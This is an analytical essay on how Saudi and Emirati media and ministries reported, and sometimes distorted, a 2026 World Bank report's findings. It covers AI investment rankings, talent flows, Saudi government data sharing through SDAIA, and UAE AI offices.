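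Timing alone can't show that private investors were following the state and not simply sharing its money. If the PIF puts $800 million into a funding round and private funds add $200 million, Quid may well record $1 billion of private investment. And if the state also promises cheap land, low taxes and a guaranteed customer, the private funds are taking little risk. In chapter 6, the World Bank warns that such terms can leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits, and that countries may outbid one another in offering them. Saudi Arabia can afford to offer more than Uzbekistan, one of the World Bank's examples, but it would still be spending public money to raise its rank in private AI investment.

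A dominant state company can also keep private investors away. Humain competes with Saudi startups for engineers, chips and government contracts, and few founders would want to bid against a company that the crown prince chairs. The WDR cites research from several countries that found industries with more politically connected firms grew more slowly and were less productive (page 211). That research isn't about Saudi AI, and a young industry may need a large company to get started. The risk grows if Humain is still the only large Saudi AI company in ten years.

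Saudi Arabia's rank can even move in the wrong direction. If the PIF alone funded a promising startup, the country would rank lower than if private investors had provided the same money. If the PIF ran short of cash and sold part of Humain to foreign investors, the country would rank higher. A high rank is good evidence that AI companies in Saudi Arabia can raise money, but poor evidence of how much AI the country is building, because so much of that depends on the state's budget.

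A breakdown of the $2.03 billion by investor would test both sides' arguments. If most of it came from funds with no Saudi state money, tenth place would show that private investors had confidence in Saudi AI companies. Another test is whether companies that started with the PIF's support can later raise money without it. Most of those later rounds have yet to take place, since at least 48 percent of the private AI investment recorded in Saudi Arabia since 2013 was made in 2025.

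## Government data sharing and AI offices in the two countries

Alongside the rankings, Gulf media reported some unranked findings about how the two governments organise their own data and AI work. MCIT highlighted a Saudi platform for sharing data between public agencies. Al Bayan highlighted AI executives in the UAE's federal bodies, a single federal authority for AI, and AI literacy.

Data sharing matters because most of the AI that governments buy serves internal functions. The World Bank's *AI's Social Impact* (2026), chapter 5 of the WDR, reports that this is true of 88.7 percent of AI systems in procurement records from many countries. A system that looks for benefit fraud, for example, may need wage, property and death records held by different agencies. Governments that answered the Bank's AI survey named data quality and availability as the most common barrier to using AI.

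### The Saudi data platform

The WDR covers the Saudi platform in one sentence on page 286. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) operates the platform, which combines data from more than 60 public agencies "while maintaining data within its own systems".

The World Bank probably meant that the data stay with each agency and SDAIA only connects them. The word "its" is ambiguous, however, and grammatically it fits SDAIA better, which would mean that the data sit together in one place under SDAIA's control. MCIT takes the first reading and writes that the data remain within the agencies' "respective systems". An endnote also supports that reading, because it contrasts the Saudi arrangement with a centralised design run by one capable team.

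Even when an agency keeps data in its own system, that system may be on SDAIA's machines. SDAIA also runs a government cloud, Deem, where other agencies can host their databases.

### How a request passes between agencies

The World Bank lists three technical parts that a data exchange needs: interfaces that let one agency's software query another's, common identifiers such as a national ID number, and catalogues of the data each agency holds. The exchange also needs rules about who may see which data. The WDR doesn't explain how these parts fit together in Saudi Arabia, but a typical exchange works roughly as follows. Suppose a housing agency needs to know whether an applicant earns less than 10,000 riyals a month.

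1. The housing agency's software checks the catalogue and finds that the social insurance agency holds wage records.
2. It sends a request containing the applicant's ID number, the question and the reason for asking.
3. The platform confirms that the request really comes from the housing agency and that a data-sharing agreement allows this question for this purpose.
4. The social insurance agency's system finds the applicant's record and checks the wage.
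5. It sends back "yes" or "no", and both agencies log the exchange.

The housing agency gets its answer without seeing the applicant's employer or past wages, and nobody makes a second copy of the wage records. But if the interface is carelessly designed and returns the whole record, the housing agency can store it, and after a few years many agencies will have copies of one another's data.

A shared platform also saves work because each agency needs only one link. Without it, 60 agencies would need 1,770 links (60 × 59 ÷ 2) to connect directly to one another. Common legal rules also save work, since agencies struggle to share data on a large scale when they negotiate every agreement case by case.

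Data exchanges differ in how much the operator can see. In Estonia's X-Road, one of the WDR's examples, data travel directly between the agencies sharing them. In other systems, data pass through a central hub, whose operator may be able to read them. The WDR doesn't specify which design SDAIA uses.

### Comparison with a central database

With a central database, the agencies copy their records into one store, and the housing agency looks up the wage there. This makes it much easier to answer questions about many people at once. An official can run one search across wage, property and family records to find every family that qualifies for housing but hasn't applied. Through an exchange, the same task could take several requests per family.

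Training an AI model also requires a large number of records. The World Bank describes a method called federated learning, which lets agencies train a model together without pooling their data. Each agency trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model's parameters to a coordinator, which combines them. The records never leave the agency, but every agency needs computers and staff that can do the training.

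An exchange usually protects privacy better than a central database, because each request can be limited to a single fact. But much of the danger to privacy comes from combining records, which an exchange also allows. Someone with permission to ask 60 agencies about the same ID number could build almost as full a profile as a central database. The protection therefore depends on how narrow the permissions are and whether anyone checks the logs.

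The choice is less clear for security. A thief who breaks into a central database may get everything, while a break-in at one agency exposes only that agency's records. But if 60 agencies keep separate databases, each needs a competent security team, and some teams will be weak. The World Bank suggests in an endnote that a centralised design may be better where technical capacity is uneven.

Physical attacks are a separate risk. In 2022 Ukraine moved more than 100 state registries to international cloud providers, and its services kept running after attacks destroyed equipment in the country. The drone strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026 give Saudi Arabia a similar reason to keep backups far apart. Neither a data exchange nor a central database provides such backups by itself.

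An exchange also gives each agency more control, at least formally, because the agency can refuse a request, while the operator of a central database can combine records without asking. How far an agency can use that right depends on who sets the rules, which in Saudi Arabia is largely SDAIA. SDAIA operates the platform and also supervises compliance with the country's Personal Data Protection Law, so it judges whether data sharing is lawful even though its own work benefits from more of it. A separate regulator would remove that conflict of interest.

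### AI executives and a federal authority in the UAE

The UAE's arrangements also get one sentence, on page 279, which says that the UAE has put AI executives in federal bodies and set up "a unified federal authority for AI, data, and digital government". The WDR gives no founding decision or date for either. Its source is a 2026 article on the news site Global Government Forum, whose headline announces the authority's creation, so it was probably only months old when the WDR came out.

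Dubai, one of the UAE's seven emirates, had chief AI officers earlier. In June 2024 its crown prince appointed 22 of them to the emirate's own government bodies, which are separate from the federal ones in the WDR's sentence.

The sentence supports the World Bank's argument that governments get much better results when digital teams have authority over AI purchases. Governments often hire good digital staff and then leave them out of decisions about which AI to buy, how to build systems and how to spend the budget, which the Bank argues wastes their skills. Al Bayan says the Bank judged that the Emirati offices strengthen such decisions. The WDR cites the UAE as an example but doesn't assess how well the offices work.

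The WDR doesn't say whether the UAE's executives have power over budgets or only write strategies and organise training. The difference matters if, for example, a supplier offers a ministry a cheap AI system under a contract that doesn't let the ministry take its data elsewhere. An executive with power over the budget could reject the contract or demand better terms, while one without it could only give a warning, which the ministry might ignore.

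A federal authority with executives in each ministry resembles the structure that the WDR recommends in its seventh spotlight. In that structure, a central body sets common standards and direction, and ministries apply them in their own fields. This should stop ministries from buying incompatible systems while leaving decisions about hospitals, for example, to people who understand them. The WDR also warns that other ministries may contest a lead agency's authority, and that a new AI body without enough money and staff can amount to "AI-washing", which changes little in practice.

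The spotlight's case studies are Singapore, Egypt and Bangladesh, not the UAE. Dedicated AI agencies aren't rare among rich countries, as 39 percent of the 69 high-income countries in the WDR's sample have one. The UAE seems more distinctive in combining AI, data and digital government in one authority while also having executives inside the ministries. This arrangement could speed up decisions or leave two sets of officials unsure who is in charge.

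### AI literacy for teachers

In a passage about school curricula on page 243, the World Bank says the UAE has "embedded AI literacy into its national competency framework". It cites a 2025 UNESCO document about the UAE's National Educators Competency Framework, so the framework is for teachers and other educators.

Al Bayan describes AI literacy as essential to preparing the workforce for the future. It also reports that the UAE's framework focuses on responsible use, checking AI's answers, and awareness of risks and ethics. That description closely follows the WDR's general definition of AI literacy, which appears just before the Emirati example, but the WDR doesn't say what the Emirati framework contains.

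Starting with teachers makes sense, because in an international survey 41 percent of teachers had used AI in their teaching in the past year and 65 percent reported a strong need for training. But a competency framework only sets out what teachers should know. To find out whether it works, the UAE would have to test whether teachers can spot a chatbot's mistakes and whether their pupils learn to do so too, and the WDR reports no such test.

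### Descriptions and measured results

These passages all describe arrangements without reporting what they achieved. Page 279 mentions the UAE but gives no figures for it. The same page reports that AI coding assistants saved technical staff in the British public sector an average of 56 minutes per working day, and that Brazil's government platform has more than 156 million registered users and offers more than 4,000 services.

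The only figure for the Saudi platform is the number of agencies, which counts each agency the same regardless of how much data it shares or how many requests it answers. More useful figures would include the number of requests the platform handles, the number it refuses, and the time it saves citizens.

Most of the information originally comes from the two governments. For its sentence on Saudi Arabia, the WDR cites a September 2024 press release from the state-run Saudi Press Agency about a report by SDAIA. The count of 60 agencies therefore went from SDAIA to the press agency and then to the World Bank, and MCIT later cited the result as international recognition. The UNESCO document's file name suggests that it came from the UAE's education ministry. For the UAE's residency incentives (page 256), the WDR cites a blog post on the website BusinessDubai.

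Governments know their own institutions best, so these sources are reasonable evidence that the platform, the offices and the framework exist, but weak evidence of how well they work.

MCIT also notes that Saudi Arabia came second in the World Bank's 2025 GovTech Maturity Index. This is an actual ranking by the Bank and is more informative about Saudi digital government than the sentence on SDAIA. The WDR uses the index for its chart of government information systems, but it warns that officials often use such systems inconsistently and enter poor data, which can happen even in a country with a high score.

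### The survey of governments

Al Bayan correctly reports that the UAE was one of 17 high-income economies that answered the core module of the World Bank's AI and Data for Better Governance Survey. Saudi Arabia was also in this group. The other 40 of the 57 respondents were 12 low-income, 12 lower-middle-income and 16 upper-middle-income economies.

The 57 economies are the 44 percent of those invited that completed this module. Their participation was useful to the researchers but was not an award, although the newspaper presents the UAE's inclusion as confirmation of the country's active role in shaping future policy.

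The survey's core module went to digital agencies or to ministries that do the same job. Other modules covered health, education, tax, public finance, the civil service and procurement. Agencies reported on their own work, which gave them a reason to present it favourably. Those that replied may also be more advanced than those that didn't.

The passages about SDAIA, the Emirati offices and AI literacy don't rely on this survey. The WDR's charts give only group averages, but some of the individual answers would be useful. One question is whether any government AI project uses digital public infrastructure, which includes data exchange. Saudi Arabia's answer would help show whether the SDAIA platform supports AI or mainly ordinary paperwork. Another question is how governments evaluate their AI investments, and the UAE's answer would show whether anyone measures what its new offices achieve.

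### Errors and outside scrutiny

The WDR cites no independent evaluation of the Saudi platform or the Emirati offices. It discusses privacy concerns in general but raises none about either. Citizens usually can't opt out when a government collects their data, and the World Bank warns of mass surveillance and of systems that harm many people before anyone corrects them.

Two of its cases show how errors in government systems can harm people. Between 2015 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority's automated system wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, many of them from migrant backgrounds. Some lost their jobs or went bankrupt, and the government resigned in 2021. In another country, a system denied a 67-year-old widow subsidised grain because it wrongly matched her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name.

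A common ID number makes the second kind of mistake less likely, but it can't correct a wrong record. If the social insurance agency has the wrong wage for the housing applicant, the housing agency receives only a "no" and can't see why. The applicant needs a way to find out which agency supplied the answer and to have it corrected.

A parliamentary inquiry examined the Dutch system, and journalists and civil society groups uncovered thousands of cases like the widow's. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both restrict the press and independent organisations, so similar errors there would be less likely to become public. The UAE's 2021 federal data protection law also exempts government data and the public bodies that handle personal data, so a resident who objects to how a ministry uses their data would have to rely on other rules or on the ministry itself.

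## How Gulf media and governments reported the findings

For two days after the World Bank published the WDR on 4 August 2026, newspapers in the region treated it as a warning to poorer countries. Stories about the UAE's rankings began on 6 August, and stories about Saudi Arabia's began on 12 August. The earliest dated article to put the UAE in the top 10 for ChatGPT use, a claim the WDR doesn't support, ran in a Dubai newspaper. The WDR does place Saudi Arabia in the top 10 for private AI investment, and that ranking spread through two texts distributed by the state-run Saudi Press Agency (SPA).

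### A warning to developing countries

In its press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the World Bank told poorer countries to get the basics in place first. Nearly one-third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access.

Fitzgerald led with the same message in The National on publication day. Nayyar called AI a "golden opportunity" that countries could miss if they didn't build the foundations for it. Fitzgerald also cited an IMF estimate that AI will affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and about 40 percent worldwide. Nayyar said the discussion about jobs has a different starting point in developing countries, where many more people do manual work. The UAE and Saudi Arabia appear only in the second half of the story, as Nayyar's two case studies.

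The Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat followed early on 5 August with *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026), which used material from the news agency AFP. The article quotes Gill as saying that poorer countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. It also covers the risks, including biased government systems that destroy public trust and the loss of the middle-class jobs that let people move up. It does not mention the AI sector in Saudi Arabia or the UAE.

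### The UAE as a global AI power

Al Bayan, part of the government-owned group Dubai Media, published its article at 17:26 on 6 August under a headline that translates as "World Bank: The UAE is among the leading global powers in artificial intelligence". The WDR does not describe the UAE this way. The article is the earliest dated one to contain either of the two claims that the WDR contradicts: that the UAE is in the top 10 for ChatGPT use, and that it ranks first for the inflow of top AI authors and inventors. Al Bayan revised the article 45 minutes later but kept both claims.

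Gulf News ran Ata's account the next morning. It covers the same subjects as Al Bayan's in the same order, from Falcon to the federal AI authority, omitting only the survey of governments and American technology companies' spending. It also repeats both mistakes. Two people reading the WDR separately would be unlikely to write such similar articles, so either Ata worked from Al Bayan's text or both articles drew on a third, such as a press release, but the publication times don't show which.

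Al Bayan gave a past average of −2 for the UAE's inflow of top authors and inventors, which was wrong but could be checked. Ata dropped the number but kept the phrase "sharp reversal". Al Bayan also presented the UAE's path as the one the World Bank recommends for most developing economies. That was already muddled, because the Bank advises them to adapt existing AI models, while the article had just praised the UAE for building its own from scratch. Ata left out the developing economies and wrote that the World Bank said the UAE "offers a model" for other countries.

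Gulf News gave the article several headlines. The one on the page reports that the World Bank ranks the UAE "among global leaders in artificial intelligence". The one for links on social media mentions the UAE's top-10 place for ChatGPT, which is the least accurate part of the story.

On 8 August, Middle East AI News reported the correct top-20 place and noted that the WDR isn't a ranking exercise. It was the only one of the three to report that the UAE ranked tenth for average inflow of top authors and inventors in 2011–24, with a value of just 1. The outlet took this as a reminder that the UAE is stronger in its wider AI workforce than in frontier research.

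The article has its own mistakes, however. It gives the United Kingdom's inflow as 2 instead of 20, and it says that the five American companies will spend $572 billion in 2026. That is the UAE's annual output; the companies plan to spend $775 billion. Al Bayan reported the spending correctly but didn't mention that it exceeds the UAE's annual output.

### Two Saudi texts and their copies

The Saudi communications ministry issued its statement on 12 August. The Saudi Press Agency (SPA) distributed an Arabic version the same evening, and Al Madina published it at 21:13 as *تقرير البنك الدولي 2026 يبرز تقدم المملكة في الاستثمار واستقطاب الكفاءات* (2026) ("World Bank Report 2026 highlights the Kingdom's progress in investment and attracting talent"). The ministry's page has a date but no time, so it isn't clear whether the ministry or SPA published first.

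MCIT took "top 10" from page 250 of the WDR and gave neither the exact place nor the year of the data.

Other outlets copied the statement with varying amounts of editing. Al Riyadh Daily reprinted the English text in full. Arab News opened its story on 13 August with nearly the same sentence, replacing "highlighting" with "identifying" in the phrase "highlighting it as an attractive destination for AI talent". Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among top 10 global AI investors* (2026) looks like a separate translation of the Arabic. APP, Pakistan's state news agency, condensed the text and credited SPA in *Saudi Arabia among world's top 10 in AI investment*.

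A second SPA text circulated at the same time and began with a different government body. *Saudi Arabia Ranks Among the Top 10 Global AI Investors*, as published in Al Riyadh Daily, opens by saying that the World Bank highlighted the role of the Kingdom, "represented by" SDAIA, in integrating government data. Investment, the subject of the headline, comes third. Bahrain's GDN Online carried nearly the same text with British spelling. The second text omits the ministry's statistics and the Saudi communications minister's seat on the WDR's advisory panel, which the ministry had disclosed.

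### From one sentence to a global model

MCIT wrote that the World Bank presents the SDAIA platform as "a model for structured data exchange" that strengthens governance, trust and data protection. The WDR's one sentence about the platform contains no such praise.

Some other versions were more strongly worded in their praise. The news agency of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (UNA) translated the second SPA text under the title *The World Bank ranks Saudi Arabia among the top ten countries globally*, and called the Saudi experience "a model to be emulated". In the translation, the data also stays within "its systems", which again leaves unclear whose systems these are. On the evening of 12 August, the Saudi newspaper Al Yaum had already run the first SPA text under a headline that translates as "World Bank: Saudi Arabia is an advanced global model in the AI race", which applied the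 word "model" to the whole country rather than to a data platform.

Some coverage also presented the ministry's own conclusions as the World Bank's. MCIT ended its statement by writing that the findings "affirm" Saudi Arabia's integrated approach, which is the ministry's interpretation, but Ajel News' English version says "the World Bank report affirms" it. The ministry's English statement reports the tax incentives and special economic zones as the World Bank's finding, then adds in a separate sentence that this national approach also develops talent, startups and energy. The Arabic text that Al Madina printed combines all of this in one sentence beginning "the report indicated", although page 250 of the World Bank report covers only the incentives and the zones.

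Some coverage also made it hard to tell which statistics came from the WDR. The ministry wrote that Saudi Arabia's technology workforce had grown from 150,000 in 2018 to about 426,000, that women held 35 percent of jobs in communications and information technology, and that the digital economy made up 16 percent of GDP. It separated these figures from the WDR's with phrases such as "this progress builds on". Fast Company Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks among top 10 global markets for private AI investment* repeats them between findings from the WDR without giving a source, so a reader could easily assume that the World Bank had measured them all.

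### Investment, investors and 3.08

Saudi Arabia ranked tenth for the money its AI companies raised, not for money it invested. Ajel News and Al Riyadh Daily both got this backwards in headlines that called Saudi Arabia one of the "top 10 global AI investors". The Syrian state news agency's Spanish service ran the headline *Arabia Saudita se consolida entre los diez mayores inversores privados en IA* (Almalla, 2026), which calls the kingdom one of the ten largest private investors in AI, although a state can't be a private investor. The text of all three articles describes the measure correctly.

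Akhbaar24's *المملكة ضمن أكبر 10 دول في الاستثمار بالذكاء الاصطناعي* ("The Kingdom is among the 10 biggest countries in AI investment") left the word "private" out of its headline and summary, while the business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah kept it. The omission matters because the WDR has no ranking that includes state money.

The least accurately reported figure was 3.08, the average number of top AI authors and inventors that Saudi Arabia gained per month in 2025. MCIT called it "a net inflow of 3.08" and gave no unit. The second SPA text gives it right after a sentence about AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank: Saudi Arabia Ranks Among Top 10 Global AI Investors* merges the two measures and reports 3.08 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members, but the correct figure is 1.77. At 3.08, Saudi Arabia would have come third on that list instead of fourth. GDN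 Online and Al Riyadh Daily printed the same text with the measures still separate, so the mistake probably arose at Asharq Al-Awsat.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Claim | Does the WDR support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald, The National | 4 August | Developing countries have a narrow window | Yes |
| Al Bayan | 6 August | UAE in the top 10 for ChatGPT use | No |
| Al Bayan | 6 August | UAE first for inflow of top AI authors and inventors | No |
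| Ata, Gulf News | 7 August | Both of Al Bayan's claims | No |
| Middle East AI News | 8 August | UAE in the top 20 for ChatGPT use | Yes |
| Middle East AI News | 8 August | American companies to spend $572 billion | No |
| MCIT | 12 August | Saudi Arabia in the top 10 for private AI investment | Yes |
| MCIT | 12 August | Saudi Arabia a model for government data integration | Partly |
| Ajel News | 12 August | Saudi Arabia a top-10 AI investor (headline) | No |
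| Asharq Al-Awsat | 12 August or soon after | 3.08 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members | No |

### What the coverage left out

None of the articles that gave the figures 2.58 and 3.08 explained that these are researchers gained per month. They equal about 31 researchers a year for the UAE and 37 for Saudi Arabia, totals that would have been easier to understand but much less impressive.

The coverage also left out most of the companies that supplied the data. Al Bayan, Gulf News and Middle East AI News credited the AI Index for the LinkedIn figures. MCIT named LinkedIn but not Stanford, whose AI Index was also the source of the investment ranking MCIT reported. None of the four mentioned Semrush, Zeki or Quid, which provided the data on ChatGPT, top researchers and investment. Readers would naturally have assumed that the World Bank collected the data itself.

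The coverage was better at conveying which countries the WDR is meant for. MCIT called it an assessment of AI's effects on developing economies, and Al Bayan mentioned the UAE's high-income status when it described the survey of governments. Ata's article mentioned neither. None of these accounts explained that the World Bank was using the UAE and Saudi Arabia, both rich countries, as examples in a study of poorer countries.

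Each country's coverage also left out the measures on which that country did badly. The UAE articles don't mention that the country is missing from the top 15 for private AI investment. The Saudi texts don't mention that Saudi Arabia is missing from the top 20 for ChatGPT use, or that it lost top authors and inventors on average between 2011 and 2024. MCIT reported the data-centre incentives on page 250 but not the Iranian drone strikes on Gulf data centres that the World Bank describes on page 251.

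Emirati and Saudi coverage differed in how it treated the other country. Al Bayan and Gulf News named Saudi Arabia among the five economies with the highest inflow of AI workers, but wrongly put the UAE ahead of it for top authors and inventors. MCIT listed Saudi Arabia "alongside Luxembourg, Australia, and Switzerland" but left out the UAE, which came second. MCIT's Arabic version, Ajel News, APP and Fast Company Middle East also left the UAE off the list. Fast Company Middle East did mention the UAE elsewhere, and it included the World Bank's warning that a few companies and rich countries dominate AI development.

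### Vision 2030 and the "Year of AI"

Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) used the report to promote two national programmes, including Vision 2030, the plan launched in 2016 to make the Saudi economy less dependent on oil. The ministry credited the World Bank's "international recognition" to the leadership's support and the approach that Vision 2030 established. It didn't attribute this explanation to the Bank.

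The plan could plausibly have helped attract the $2.03 billion that investors put into Saudi AI companies, since it had been running for almost a decade by then. But it's unclear from that figure how much of the money would have come without the plan.

The Saudi cabinet named 2026 the "Year of AI" on 10 March 2026, and MCIT wrote that this lent the WDR's release "particular significance". The investment and talent figures end in December 2025, and the WDR's source for the SDAIA platform dates from September 2024. These results all predate the Year of AI, so they can't be evidence that it works. In its second text, SPA said only that the release coincided with the Year of AI, which is accurate.

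### A habit of reporting rankings

The August stories resembled earlier coverage of Saudi AI. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia consolidates position as global AI leader* (2025), published eleven months before the ministry's statement, also came from an SPA text. That December, Arab News and the Dubai newspaper Gulf News both reported that Saudi Arabia had placed fifth for growth in the Global AI Index, a commercial ranking. Gulf News gave the Saudi result its own headline, and Al Amir's article, *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th globally in AI growth, first in Arab world*, credited SDAIA and Vision 2030, much as the ministry would in August.

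Emirati newspapers have relied more on Microsoft's figures. In January 2026, the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad published Reddy's (2026) *UAE tops world in AI adoption, extends its lead over nations*, and in September Jassem reported that the lead had widened again. The UAE's first place in Microsoft's ranking is a stronger and more recent result than its place in the World Bank's top 20.

On 2 July, shortly before the WDR came out, the Saudi news site Almowaten ran a story whose headline translates as "World Bank: Saudi Arabia offers a global model for responsible innovation in AI in education". The Bank had documented a Saudi initiative for testing AI in education. Al Yaum's headline six weeks later is worded similarly, but the two stories concern different publications.

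With this many rankings, a country that does moderately well will nearly always have something to announce. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of making the top 10 on any one list. If ten lists come out in a year and are unrelated to one another, its chance of making at least one top 10 is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent

Real lists overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a government can still choose which results to publicise. For example, the December headlines about the Global AI Index led with fifth place for growth, while the ministry gave the overall rank as 14th the following August.

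### A more cautious view from Abu Dhabi

Two months before the WDR came out, a comment article in The National celebrated the UAE's first place in Microsoft's ranking but warned that such figures "measure usage, not sophistication". It distinguished people who use AI to draft emails from those who use it to make medical breakthroughs. The article argued that the UAE "remains a buyer and deployer of frontier technology" and that the country's critical challenge was to turn adoption into innovation of its own.

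This is hard to reconcile with Al Bayan's description of a global AI power that builds advanced models from scratch. The comment is a little unfair because it omits Falcon, which shows that the UAE can train its own models. But Falcon isn't a frontier model, and on that point the comment is closer to the evidence than the August headlines were.

The article argues that most of the economic value over the next decade will come from using AI widely, and it doesn't treat buying AI as a failure. It compares AI with the railway, which Britain invented and America used to build a continent. The World Bank similarly advises poorer countries to adopt and adapt before trying to advance. On this view, the UAE's real achievement is its heavy use of AI, and there is no need to present the country as a frontier developer as well.

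### The claims after August

Nayyar's remark to The National is the only World Bank comment on the two countries in this coverage. He made it on 4 August, before the ranking stories appeared, so he was not confirming or correcting them.

News coverage soon used the Saudi claim as background. In August, Ajel News reported on a television interview about competitiveness in general, in which Badr Al-Badrani said that Saudi Arabia was joining the ranks of advanced countries. Ajel added the country's top-10 place from the World Bank for context.

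On 18 August, six days after its statement on the WDR, MCIT published *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026), which contains seven world placings in AI and doesn't mention the World Bank's report. It gives a source for only one placing, 14th in the Global AI Index. One of the unsourced placings is first in the world for growth in specialised AI talent. In November, Akhbaar24 reported a study by SDAIA that put Saudi Arabia third for growth in AI talent. The two bodies may have used different measures, but readers can't tell from the two accounts.

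SPA covered the World Bank again in October, when the Bank published a report on AI and jobs in the Middle East and North Africa. Al Yaum ran SPA's account on 9 October under a headline that translates as "World Bank praises the Kingdom's experience in developing AI models". According to the article, the Bank considers Saudi Arabia a global reference in the field.

The investment ranking appeared again on 11 November in the Saudi newspaper Al Watan, this time without being attributed to the World Bank. Al-Fuhaid's *بـ 7.5 مليارات ريال.. السعودية عاشرة العالم في استثمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) ("At 7.5 billion riyals, Saudi Arabia is tenth in the world in AI investment") credits the data to Visual Capitalist, a company that publishes charts. The ten countries and their amounts match the AI Index to the first decimal place. Within a year, Gulf readers had therefore seen the same measurement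 attributed to Stanford, the World Bank and Visual Capitalist, and could have mistaken it for three separate findings.

Al-Fuhaid gave the exact rank, year and amount, which the ministry had left out. The article puts investment in all other countries at $6.9 billion, but Stanford's world total leaves about $15.7 billion for them. The smaller figure is consistent with the total for the five countries ranked 11th to 15th, so the chart probably covered only the top fifteen. Al-Fuhaid also reads the Saudi total as a sign of growing trust among international investors, but the list doesn't show who invested, so the money could equally have come from Saudis.
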